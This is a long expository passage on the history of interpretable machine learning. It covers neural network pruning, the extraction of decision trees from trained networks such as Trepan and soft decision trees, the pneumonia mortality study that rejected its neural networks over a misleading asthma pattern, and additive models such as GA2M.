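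In another test, the right answer was yes if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and the other learned the exception, with average relevance estimates of 1.49 and 0.17 respectively. Removing the second unit would leave a network that could be described as "A and B", but it would be wrong in one of the 16 possible cases. Mozer and Smolensky accepted that loss, writing that people might prefer a simple network that is right 95% of the time to a complex one that is always right.

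Simplifying did not always reduce accuracy. In a task of sorting drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound, two of the seven features were enough, and either of two pairs worked. The program trimmed the inputs to one of those pairs in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would have done so 9.5% of the time (2 of the 21 possible pairs).

Starting with a large network and trimming it could also work better than starting small. On a task where the network had to select one of four inputs, networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs, while those trimmed from eight to four never failed. But these were all toy problems, and Mozer and Smolensky measured error on the training cases, so the results are little evidence of accuracy on new ones.

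### Removing single weights

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla removed individual parameters from a network and tested the trimmed network on new cases. The original network recognised digits, including handwritten ones from zip codes, and had 2,578 adjustable parameters, many of them shared between connections. They used about 9,300 examples for training and 3,350 for testing.

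*Optimal Brain Damage* ranked parameters by saliency, the amount by which the training error would rise if a parameter were set to zero. Training had already brought the error to a minimum, where its slope is zero, so the estimate depends on how sharply the error curves. For a parameter with value *u*, the estimated rise is *hu*²/2, where *h* is the second derivative of the error with respect to that parameter. A weight of 2 with *h* = 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with *h* = 1 has a saliency of 0.125, so the larger weight is the better one to remove.

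The formula treats each parameter separately, although removing one can make another more important. It predicted the error well until about 800 parameters (30%) had been removed, after which the error rose faster than predicted. Removing the least salient parameters first raised the error much less than removing the smallest first. Removing them at random was so much worse that the results did not fit on the same graph. When Le Cun and colleagues retrained the network after the cuts, they could remove about 1,500 parameters (60%) with almost no change in training or test error.

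They also used charts of saliency to redesign an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. To their surprise, the charts showed that large groups of parameters were expendable, so they removed an entire layer, which halved the number of parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training cases and by 50% on the test cases, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. The first cuts to an overgrown decision tree can also make it slightly more accurate.

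In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) objected that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, takes account of how weights affect each other's importance. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's NETtalk had about 18,000 weights. Hassibi and Stork pruned a network of their own to 1,560 weights and reported better results on new cases. But neither their network nor the digit network, which still had about 1,000 parameters, was small enough to read by eye.

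### Why pictures stop working

The networks that people could read were tiny. The symmetry network has 17 adjustable numbers, the drawing of the family-tree network showed 144 of its 576 connections, and a pneumonia network from the 1990s had about 600 weights. Researchers could make a network smaller by using fewer units or inputs, but it could then fit the training data less well. With no hidden units, NETtalk still had more than 5,000 weights and scored only 82% on its 1,000 training words, compared with 98% with 120 hidden units. With 80 hidden units, widening its input from seven letters to eleven raised the score from 95% to 97.5%. These scores measure how well each version fit the training words, not how much accuracy a smaller network would lose on new words.

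Information spread over many units is hard to interpret even on a bigger screen. In NETtalk, a reader who had identified every unit that responded to a letter would still have needed to know what their combined activity meant. Later image heat maps avoided this problem by marking regions of the input picture instead of drawing the network's weights.

Plotting a model's behaviour instead of its weights has another limit, because a flat plot can show only a few inputs at once. Statisticians had this problem with residual plots, which they use to check whether a model fits. A residual is the true value minus the prediction. If the model has missed a pattern, the residuals should show a trend when plotted against the inputs.

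Suppose the true value is *x*₁*x*₂, where each input is −1 or +1 equally often and independently of the other. The best linear model predicts 0 every time, so its residuals are *x*₁*x*₂. At either value of *x*₁, half the residuals are −1 and half are +1, so a plot of them against *x*₁ alone looks like noise, as does a plot against *x*₂ alone. Only a plot that includes both inputs shows the pattern. If the true value is the product of five such inputs, any plot that includes four or fewer of them will look like noise. Partial dependence plots, a later way of drawing a model's response to one or two inputs, can miss combinations for the same reason. Drawing every combination soon becomes impractical. The spam filter's 82 inputs form 3,321 pairs and 88,560 groups of three.

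According to Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that the method could not reveal poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. Breiman was reporting the remark eight years later and arguing against relying on such checks, but the product example shows why there must be a limit of this kind. Breiman also found that the published papers he had read on using residual plots to check fit covered only two or three variables. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, standard numerical tests of fit did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

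## Trepan and the extraction of trees from neural networks

Drawing and trimming produced readable results only for very small networks. From the late 1980s, some researchers instead left the network unchanged and translated it into if-then rules or a decision tree, an approach they called rule extraction. The translation is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a more complex one. Its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.

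### Reading rules from the weights

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates the task with a single unit that has five yes/no inputs. Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit switches on if the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely. The unit switches on if

- inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on,
- inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, or
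- inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off.

In the second rule, inputs 1 and 2 contribute 10, and only input 5 could lower the total. Without the condition on input 5, the rule would sometimes fail, because the total could be 10 − 4 = 6.

A program can find such rules by testing candidates against the network, but *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ candidates, because each input can appear in a rule as on, as off or not at all. Five inputs allow 243 rules, and 20 allow about 3.5 billion. In 1988 Saito and Nakano searched for rules that linked a whole network's inputs directly to its outputs. To keep the search manageable, they limited the number of conditions in a rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training cases. They also tested each rule on just two settings of the inputs, so their program could accept rules that did not always match the network's behaviour.

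Fu's 1991 method works through the network one unit at a time, treating each as either on or off. This makes the search easier, because the sign of a weight shows whether an input can only help switch the unit on or only hinder it. The number of candidates falls to 2ⁿ for n inputs, or about a million for 20. However, the method needs a set of rules for every hidden unit, so the description grows with the network. Hidden units also often take values between on and off, and a rule for one unit doesn't help a reader when, as in NETtalk, the unit means little on its own.

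Towell and Shavlik tried to shorten the rule sets in 1993 by using *m*-of-*n* rules, which require at least *m* of *n* listed conditions to hold. The three rules above become a single rule that requires input 1 to be on and at least two of the conditions "input 2 on", "input 3 on" and "input 5 off" to hold. A rule requiring any 5 of 10 conditions replaces 252 ordinary ones. But their method relied on the weights falling into a few groups of similar values, which was most likely in networks whose starting weights came from hand-written rules. Craven concluded that the existing methods either worked only on certain kinds of network or could not handle large ones, and that lists of ordinary rules were often too long to understand.

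### How Trepan queries a network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented Trepan, a program that uses a trained network to label cases and grows a decision tree from the labelled cases. Trepan ignores the network's weights, so it works on any model that can classify a case. The name suggests trepanning, the surgical drilling of a hole in the skull, and also stands for "trees parroting networks".

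Trepan first replaces the known answers in the training data with the network's predictions, including the wrong ones, because the tree is meant to describe the network. The tree starts as a single leaf, and Trepan grows it by repeatedly replacing a leaf with a question.

C4.5 can split the leaves in any order, but Trepan has a limit on the number of questions and has to use them where they matter most. It chooses the leaf with the highest value of

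reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that reach this leaf and get the wrong label there, by the network's standard. Suppose one leaf receives 50% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them, while another receives 10% and agrees on 60%. The first scores 0.05 and the second 0.04, so Trepan splits the first, even though its answers are more reliable.

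Trepan generates extra cases to help it choose good questions. The heart-disease data in Craven and Shavlik's tests covered 303 patients, about 273 of whom were available for training at a time. After four yes/no questions, an average branch would hold only 17 of them, and C4.5 would have to use those 17 to choose its next question. Trepan creates artificial patients and has the network label them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

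Each artificial patient must fit the answers already given along the branch, so a branch for patients over 60 with chest pain gets only patients like that. Trepan draws the remaining values at random, according to how common they are in the training data. The 1995 version drew each input separately, so it could combine an age and a heart rate that no real patient would have together. The tree might then use some of its few questions to describe how the network treats impossible patients. Craven's later version partly corrected this by re-estimating the frequencies within a branch if they differed clearly from those higher up the tree.

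Trepan stops splitting a leaf when it estimates, with 95% confidence, that the network assigns at least 95% of the cases there to the same class. The user also sets a limit on the size of the whole tree. Craven and Shavlik set it at 15 questions, the number in a full tree with four levels.

### An *m*-of-*n* split

Trepan also uses *m*-of-*n* tests in its trees. Craven and Shavlik give the example 2-of-{*a*, not *b*, *c*}, which is true when at least two of the three conditions hold. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all true, the case meets two conditions, *a* and *c*, and goes down the "yes" branch. If *a* and *b* are true but *c* is false, it meets only *a* and goes down the "no" branch.

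Trepan starts the question with the best single condition, say *a*. It then tries adding other conditions, either leaving the number that must hold as it is or raising it by one. Adding "not *b*" and raising the number gives 2-of-{*a*, not *b*}. Then adding *c* without raising it gives 2-of-{*a*, not *b*, *c*}. Trepan looks for the additions that best separate the cases the network labels differently. Its search is greedy, like the one in C4.5, and can miss a better combination.

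An ordinary tree needs five tests to express this split. It tests *a*, then *b* in both branches, and then *c* wherever the first two results leave the outcome undecided. A 3-of-5 split would take 19 ordinary tests, more than Trepan's limit for a whole tree. Counting each split as one test therefore makes a Trepan tree seem easier to read than it is, and Craven and Shavlik also counted the individual conditions.

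### Accuracy, fidelity and size on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four two-class problems. Besides the heart patients, they used 468 DNA sequences, some containing a promoter (the place where a cell starts to read a gene), 20,000 DNA sequences, some of which coded for protein, and the voting records of 435 members of Congress. The fifth column below shows the share of the network's accuracy gain over C4.5 that the Trepan tree recovered. On the heart data, the network was 13.5 points more accurate than C4.5 and the Trepan tree was 10.8 points more accurate than C4.5, so the tree recovered 80% of the gain.

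| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Lead recovered | Trepan's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 80% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 52% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 29% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 53% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every problem, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. To check whether the improvement came from the more flexible questions instead of from the network, Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which learns trees with *m*-of-*n* questions directly from the data. Its accuracy on the four problems was 74.6%, 83.5%, 90.9% and 87.8%, which was higher than C4.5's on two, lower on the other two, and lower than Trepan's on all four. The network's labels and the extra cases therefore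 seem to account for most of the improvement, except on protein coding, where ID2-of-3 achieved about half of Trepan's small gain over C4.5.

Craven chose the four problems because networks did better than trees on them, so they are not typical. For the voting data, he and Shavlik also removed the vote on physicians' fees to make the task harder. Holte's one-question rule had used that vote alone and scored 95.2%, three percentage points more than their network scored without it.

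| Data set | Questions in Trepan's tree | Conditions in Trepan's tree | Questions in C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Trepan's clearest success was on protein coding, where its tree of 10 questions replaced one of 155 and was slightly more accurate. On the promoters, Trepan's tree had fewer questions but twice as many conditions. Craven and Shavlik argued from these counts that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they did not test this with readers.

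Craven later repeated the tests with a limit of 31 questions and at least 10,000 cases used to choose each one. On protein coding, Trepan's accuracy rose to 93.1%, which recovered 73% of the network's lead. The trees had no more questions than before, but the number of conditions almost doubled, to 70.5. On the promoters, accuracy did not improve, although the number of conditions rose to 105.5, compared with 7.0 in C4.5's trees. Craven also tried a simplified version of NETtalk's task, predicting only which syllables to stress. Trepan scored 83.9% with about 26 questions. An improved ID2-of-3, trained directly on the words, scored 85.3% but used 137 questions.

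### Replacing the network or explaining it

Someone who has extracted a tree can use it in place of the network and accept the lower accuracy, or keep the network and use the tree as a post-hoc explanation, which will sometimes be wrong.

The published figures show how often each problem would arise. The heart data has only two possible answers, so whenever the network and the tree disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 5.9% of patients, and the network was 2.7 percentage points more accurate overall. The network must therefore have been right and the tree wrong on 4.3% of patients, while the reverse was true on 1.6%.

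For a hospital with 1,000 such patients, the network would classify 845 correctly and the tree 818. Switching to the tree would mean 43 patients lost a correct answer and 16 gained one, but every patient would get a true account of how the model had reached its answer. If the hospital kept the network and used the tree to explain its answers, the tree would explain an answer the network had not given for 59 patients. On the promoter data, this would happen for one sequence in seven.

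The hospital could detect those 59 cases by running both models. It would have more trouble detecting cases where the tree and the network give the same answer for different reasons. If two measurements usually rise and fall together, the tree may test one while the network relies on the other. Fidelity doesn't capture this difference because it measures only whether the answers match.

High fidelity, like high accuracy, can also mean little when one answer is much more common than the other. Craven and Shavlik's figures don't include a comparison with a surrogate that always gives the network's most common answer.

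Accuracy and fidelity can also come apart. Craven applied Trepan to a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. On 216 test days, the network correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 61.6% of the time, and the tree 60.6%. Yet they agreed on only about 80% of days. On the remaining 43 or so, each was right about half the time. A trader would have lost little by using the tree, but it was a poor guide to what the network would do. (Repeating the previous day's movement was right 52.8% of the time, and with so few days neither model was significantly better than that.)

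By contrast, *Faithful to What?*, a 2025 paper on the limits of fidelity, describes a linear surrogate that closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but was worse at predicting the actual costs.

### Born again trees and exact copies

In 1996 Leo Breiman and Nong Shang applied a similar idea to ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees. An ensemble can be as hard to follow as a neural network, even though each tree in it is readable. Breiman and Shang used the ensemble's predictions to grow a single new tree, which they called a "born again tree".

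Such a tree usually only approximates the ensemble. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal and Schiffer (2020) instead looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble for every input. This tree is faithful to the ensemble but difficult to find. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), checking whether two trees are equivalent is quick and only requires inspecting their leaves. Checking a tree against an ensemble, however, is NP-hard, so it can take unmanageably long for a large ensemble.

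An exact copy may also be far too large to read. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts neural networks into trees with the same accuracy. Four classification networks with 12 hidden units each became trees of 68 to 398 nodes, but a network with 96 hidden units that predicted forest cover became a tree of 7,638,684 nodes. That tree was no easier to read than the network, whose 88% accuracy it matched.

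Even the small trees could be needlessly complicated. The tree extracted from a network trained on the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, had 114 nodes and was 77% accurate. CART, which learned directly from the same data, had scored 95.3% in 1989. The extracted tree matched its network's predictions perfectly, so it reproduced a poor model's mistakes as well as its complexity.

### Soft decision trees

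In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) wrote that it seemed wise to give up trying to understand a deep network through its individual hidden units. Instead, they used the network to train a tree that people could follow, then made predictions with the tree in place of the network.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. An ordinary training label only identifies an image as, for example, a 3. A network might assign the same image an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 15% chance of being an 8, which also gives the new model information about which other digits the image resembles. Frosst and Hinton trained their trees on a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities.

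Their tree is "soft" because each question sends a case both ways, with different probabilities. The probability of going right is

*p* = σ(*β*(**x**·**w** + *b*)),

where **x** is the input, **w** is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The factor *β* controls how decisive the question is. With *β* at 1 and a weighted sum (including *b*) of 2, the case goes right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its leaf, and each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers.

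Small changes in the weights change these probabilities smoothly, so training can adjust the whole tree at once, as in a neural network, rather than choosing one question at a time as CART does. Frosst and Hinton had to penalise questions that sent nearly all cases the same way, because training otherwise tended to get stuck.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A soft tree with eight levels reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels. Distillation raised this to 96.76%, while the network scored 99.21%. Distillation therefore closed almost half of the gap, but the distilled tree made about four times as many errors as the network (3.24% against 0.79%).

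On a data set of capital letters described by simple numerical measurements, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%. The group of networks that supplied the labels scored 95.9%, so distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap. In predicting the result of a Connect 4 game from a position, the tree's accuracy rose from 78.63% to 80.60%.

These trees are also harder to read than Trepan's. Each question about a digit assigns a weight to every one of the image's 784 pixels, so explaining one prediction takes eight questions with 6,272 weights in total. Frosst and Hinton drew each set of weights as a picture. In a smaller tree with four levels, one picture clearly shows a question that separates 3s from 8s using the two places where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. In the Connect 4 tree, the first question separates games played near the edges of the board from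 games played in the centre. The inputs for the letters have no spatial layout, so their weights can't be drawn in this way.

Frosst and Hinton used only the answer from the tree's most likely leaf, so that an explanation involved just eight questions. Averaging the answers of all the leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each one, was marginally more accurate, but an explanation would then have involved all 255 questions in the tree.

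### Recent tree surrogates

Surrogate trees still often disagree with the models they imitate. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a tree with 100 leaves to imitate a neural network that chooses how to reconfigure a power grid. The tree's first choice matched the network's in 78.3% of test situations. In the rest, an engineer using the tree to explain the network would be looking at a different action from the one the network chose. The first choice of one model was almost always among the other's top three, but that is reassuring only if those three actions affect the grid similarly.

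Using several trees can improve fidelity. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) used sets of one to ten trees to imitate random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of randomised trees. Larger sets generally matched the forest more closely and predicted more accurately, but were longer to read. On real data, trees taken unchanged from the forest usually did better on both measures than smaller trees assembled from its parts.

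More recent work also suggests that a tree does not always learn more from an accurate model than from the data. *MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) compared ordinary CART trees with CART trees trained on labels from TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. All the trees had at most five levels. With up to 200 training cases, learning from TabPFN did not help. On the two-class problems in one benchmark, the average AUC was 0.659 for the trees that imitated TabPFN and 0.670 for ordinary CART. In a second benchmark it was 0.748 and 0.759, and both differences are small compared with the variation between problems. With up to 1,000 cases, the trees that imitated TabPFN had the best average rank of all the methods tested.

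## The pneumonia study that rejected its neural networks

Craven and Shavlik extracted trees so that people could keep using a network they couldn't read. A research group in Pittsburgh faced the same problem in the 1990s and decided not to use its networks. The group had trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of the readable models contained a dangerous rule. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks, then advised against trying them on patients because they might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

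The project's papers show that the loss of accuracy depended heavily on which models and data are compared, though advocates of interpretable models often describe the pneumonia study as a choice between safety and accuracy.

### Choosing patients to treat at home

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project brought together doctors and computer scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Hospital care for pneumonia is expensive and many patients recover safely at home, so the group wanted a model that could identify patients at low risk. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the ideal model as one that needs only a few findings and that a physician could work out on paper.

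The first data set covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% died. The group used 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing.

Accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness here. When Ambrosino and colleagues' rule learner weighted missed deaths and unnecessary admissions equally, it classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it labelled 422 of the 451 who died as low risk. Labelling everybody low risk would have scored 89.6%. When a missed death was weighted 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary admission, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but the results were far more useful. The program labelled 1,521 patients low risk, about a third of the total, and 15 of them (1%) died, which was about the rate the doctors were willing to accept.

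A more basic problem was that every patient in the data had been treated in hospital, while the group wanted to know who would survive without hospital care. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) state in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that they had to assume a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low one at home. Sending patients home at random to test this would have been unethical. They planned instead to study patients treated in both settings, and suggested a trial in which some doctors would have the model's advice and others would not.

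### Eight models with similar error rates

Cooper and colleagues compared eight models, which differed enormously in size.

| Model | Inputs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20 | 20 inputs plus 9 combinations of them |
| Logistic regression on inputs chosen by a causal-search program | 9 | 10 numbers |
| Bayesian network | 6 | 111 numbers |
| Simple Bayes | 20 | 136 numbers |
| Small tree with a logistic regression at each split | 20 | 127 numbers |
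| Rules (average of six rule sets) | 41 | 204 rules with 475 conditions |
| Neural network | 46 | about 600 weights |
| Nearest neighbours | 46 | all 9,847 training patients |

The last method finds the 400 past patients most similar to the new one and reports the share who died, so there is no model to read.

Cooper and colleagues had each model pick out the patients most likely to survive, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and counted how many of them had died. At each cutoff, the death rates in the groups the models picked were within one percentage point of each other. In the safest 30%, all were below 1.5%. No model differed significantly from logistic regression, and they estimated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some comparisons more than two million, to establish a difference.

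Logistic regression may have had an unfair advantage, because its builders chose its candidate inputs using all 14,199 patients, including the test cases. Two of the other models also used those inputs.

One percentage point is also a large gap when death rates are this low. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the random split many times for two of the methods, the death rate in the safest 30% averaged 0.9% for the neural network and 1.5% for nearest neighbours. In a test group of 4,352 patients, that would mean about 12 deaths among those recommended for home treatment by the neural network, and about 20 by nearest neighbours.

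The comparison also used only a standard neural network. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995), in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, had already trained a better one on the same data by combining two techniques. "Rankprop" trains a network to put patients in order of risk instead of predicting 0 for each survivor and 1 for each death. "Multitask learning" trains the network to predict other things too, here laboratory results that doctors get only after admitting the patient. These results can't serve as inputs, but learning to predict them helps the hidden units detect signs of severe illness.

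With the two techniques combined, the death rate among the 10% of patients ranked safest fell from 1.40% to 0.74%, and among the half ranked safest it fell from 4.21% to 3.64%. Those networks learned from 2,000 patients and 30 inputs, so their error rates are not comparable with the 1997 ones, but the improvement suggests that the 1997 study understated what a network could do.

### The gap on the second data set

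Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used newer records of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Canada, some of whom had been treated at home. The researchers trained 11 models to predict a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies. They used up to 1,601 patients for training and the other 686 for testing, of whom 79 had a dire outcome.

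| Model | AUC with 800 training patients | AUC with 1,601 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with rankprop and multitask learning | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes, numerical inputs | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayes, inputs in categories | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayes with a hidden variable, inputs in categories | 0.820 | 0.849 |
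| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

The other four models scored between 0.809 and 0.815 on the full training set.

Ten years later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) summarised this result as an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. The figures are correct, and the gap is large. Given one patient with a dire outcome and one without, the network would rank the first as higher risk 86% of the time, and logistic regression would do so 77% of the time.

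But logistic regression was the weakest of the 11 models. Its AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.774 when the number of training patients doubled, and Cooper and colleagues suspected the way it selected its inputs. It ended up with 102 of them, so it wasn't easy to read either. The rule learner produced 35 rules using 22 inputs, while the best network was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. The rules scored 0.851, only 0.012 below the network. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only 79 dire outcomes each AUC has a standard error of nearly 0.03. Using the rules instead of the network would have lost very little accuracy on this data set, whereas logistic regression would have lost a lot.

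The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-authored, favoured the network. At one setting, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and dire outcomes followed for five of them too (1.8%). The researchers estimated that following the network's advice in American emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year. However, doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, so the estimate assumes that these patients would have done just as well at home.

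### The rule about asthma

That assumption fails for patients with asthma. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner derived a rule from one of the pneumonia data sets that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the rule looked like a mistake.

It was a real pattern in the records. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Caruana said that the asthma patients had almost half the other patients' chance of dying. The 2015 paper attributes this to hospitals usually admitting them directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk fell below average.

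An invented example shows why testing could not expose the problem. Suppose 25% of asthma patients would die without prompt intensive treatment and 6% with it, while 11% of other patients die. If every asthma patient gets the treatment, the records will show a death rate of 6% for asthma patients and 11% for the others. A model that rates asthma patients as being at lower risk will be right about both the training patients and the test patients, because the same hospitals treated both sets in the same way. Removing the pattern would make the model's test score worse. But if a hospital then used the model to send asthma patients home, 25% of them would die.

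The intensive-care explanation is less certain than most retellings suggest. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the doctors thought patients with asthma were "probably" admitted at once and "possibly" sent to intensive care. They also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing problems sooner and get to a doctor faster. The magazine Nautilus instead describes a "hospital policy" of sending asthma patients to intensive care. None of these accounts mentions a check of how the patients were treated. A model that sent these patients home would be dangerous whichever explanation is right, because they would lose the benefit of fast hospital care.

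### Why Caruana advised against the networks

Caruana assumed that his network had learned the asthma pattern too, since it had trained on the same data. That did not worry him much, because he could have retrained the network without the asthma patients or changed their recorded outcomes. He was more worried about similar patterns that the rule learner had not found. The 2015 paper gives pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive treatment, a network might learn to associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommend sending them home.

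The group therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, as a negative weight, but a person could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number. Cooper and colleagues had made a similar point in 1997, when they wrote that a trained network was difficult to inspect or add medical knowledge to.

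The project's papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005 don't mention the asthma rule or a decision to reject the networks, so both are known from Caruana's later accounts. Caruana and colleagues confirmed the asthma pattern in 2015, when they found it again in the records from the first data set.

The argument against the networks is good but not conclusive. Researchers could have tested the network for the asthma pattern by switching the asthma input on and off in each patient's record and comparing the predictions. With 46 inputs, they could have repeated this for every input. This check might have missed patterns that depended on several inputs together, but it would have revealed more than the test score did.

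The rules also failed to show every misleading pattern in the records. Caruana later found that patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease appeared to be at lower risk too, presumably for similar reasons. Reading a model shows only what that model has learned, and another model trained on the same records may have learned something else.

### Additive models

Caruana and colleagues' 2015 paper returned to the first data set with a model that they hoped would be as accurate as a network and as easy to correct as logistic regression. It was based on the generalized additive model, or GAM, which statisticians developed in the 1980s. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

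*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes/no outcome is the probability of a yes. *β*₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that converts the value of one input into a risk score. The function *g* converts a probability *p* into its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which it makes sense to add the scores. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

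A prediction takes only a few additions. A 10% risk of death corresponds to a baseline score of about −2.2. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other scores are zero, the total is −0.85, which converts to a risk of 1/(1 + *e*^0.85), or 30%. A patient under 50 scores −0.27 for age, so the same fever gives a total of −1.47 and a risk of 19%. Each additional point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, whatever the patient's other scores are.

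Statisticians usually fit the curves with splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple pieces. Caruana and colleagues instead built each curve from many small decision trees. They used boosting, in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Each tree used only one input, so the sum of the trees for that input can be plotted as a single line. The researchers repeated the process on 100 random resamplings of the patients and averaged the results, which reduced overfitting and showed how much each curve varied from sample to sample.

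The tree-built curves picked up details that splines smoothed away, such as sudden jumps in risk. On the pneumonia data, the spline version was only about as accurate as logistic regression.

### Adding pairs of inputs

An additive model can't represent a pattern in which the effect of one input depends on another. On the earlier toy problem, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is yes, giving each input its own curve works no better than giving it a single weight.

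The extended version, called GA2M, adds terms for selected pairs of inputs:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

A pair term has a separate score for each combination of its two inputs' values, so it can solve the "exactly one" problem perfectly. People can still view it as a heat map, with one input along each axis and colour showing the score.

The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, too many to read. GA2M therefore fits the best model it can without pairs, then ranks every pair by how well it explains the remaining errors. It keeps the highest-ranked pairs and uses cross-validation to decide how many. For pneumonia it kept ten, giving 56 terms. Because it considers both inputs of a pair together, it can find combinations that CART's search would miss when neither input helps alone. It still can't represent a pattern that needs three inputs at once.

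One of the ten pairs was age and cancer. The risk of death rose with age for patients without cancer, as expected, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suggest this reflects differences between childhood and adult cancers. A model with separate curves for age and cancer would have had to give both groups the same age curve.

Microsoft later released software for this kind of model under the name Explainable Boosting Machine. It adds one small tree for each input in turn and repeats this for many rounds. Each tree makes only a slight correction, so the order of the inputs has little effect, and the model tends to split the effect of a pattern among correlated inputs.

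### Reading a curve and changing it

On each graph in the pneumonia model, a point above zero means higher risk than average and a point below zero means lower risk. The age curve is low and flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, and then climbs faster, crossing zero at about 70. It reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

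The curves can also reveal problems in the records. The heart-rate curve is high at both ends but uninformative between 40 and 120, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. Cooper and colleagues had explained this coding in a note to a table in 1997, but someone who looked only at the model's accuracy would not have noticed it.

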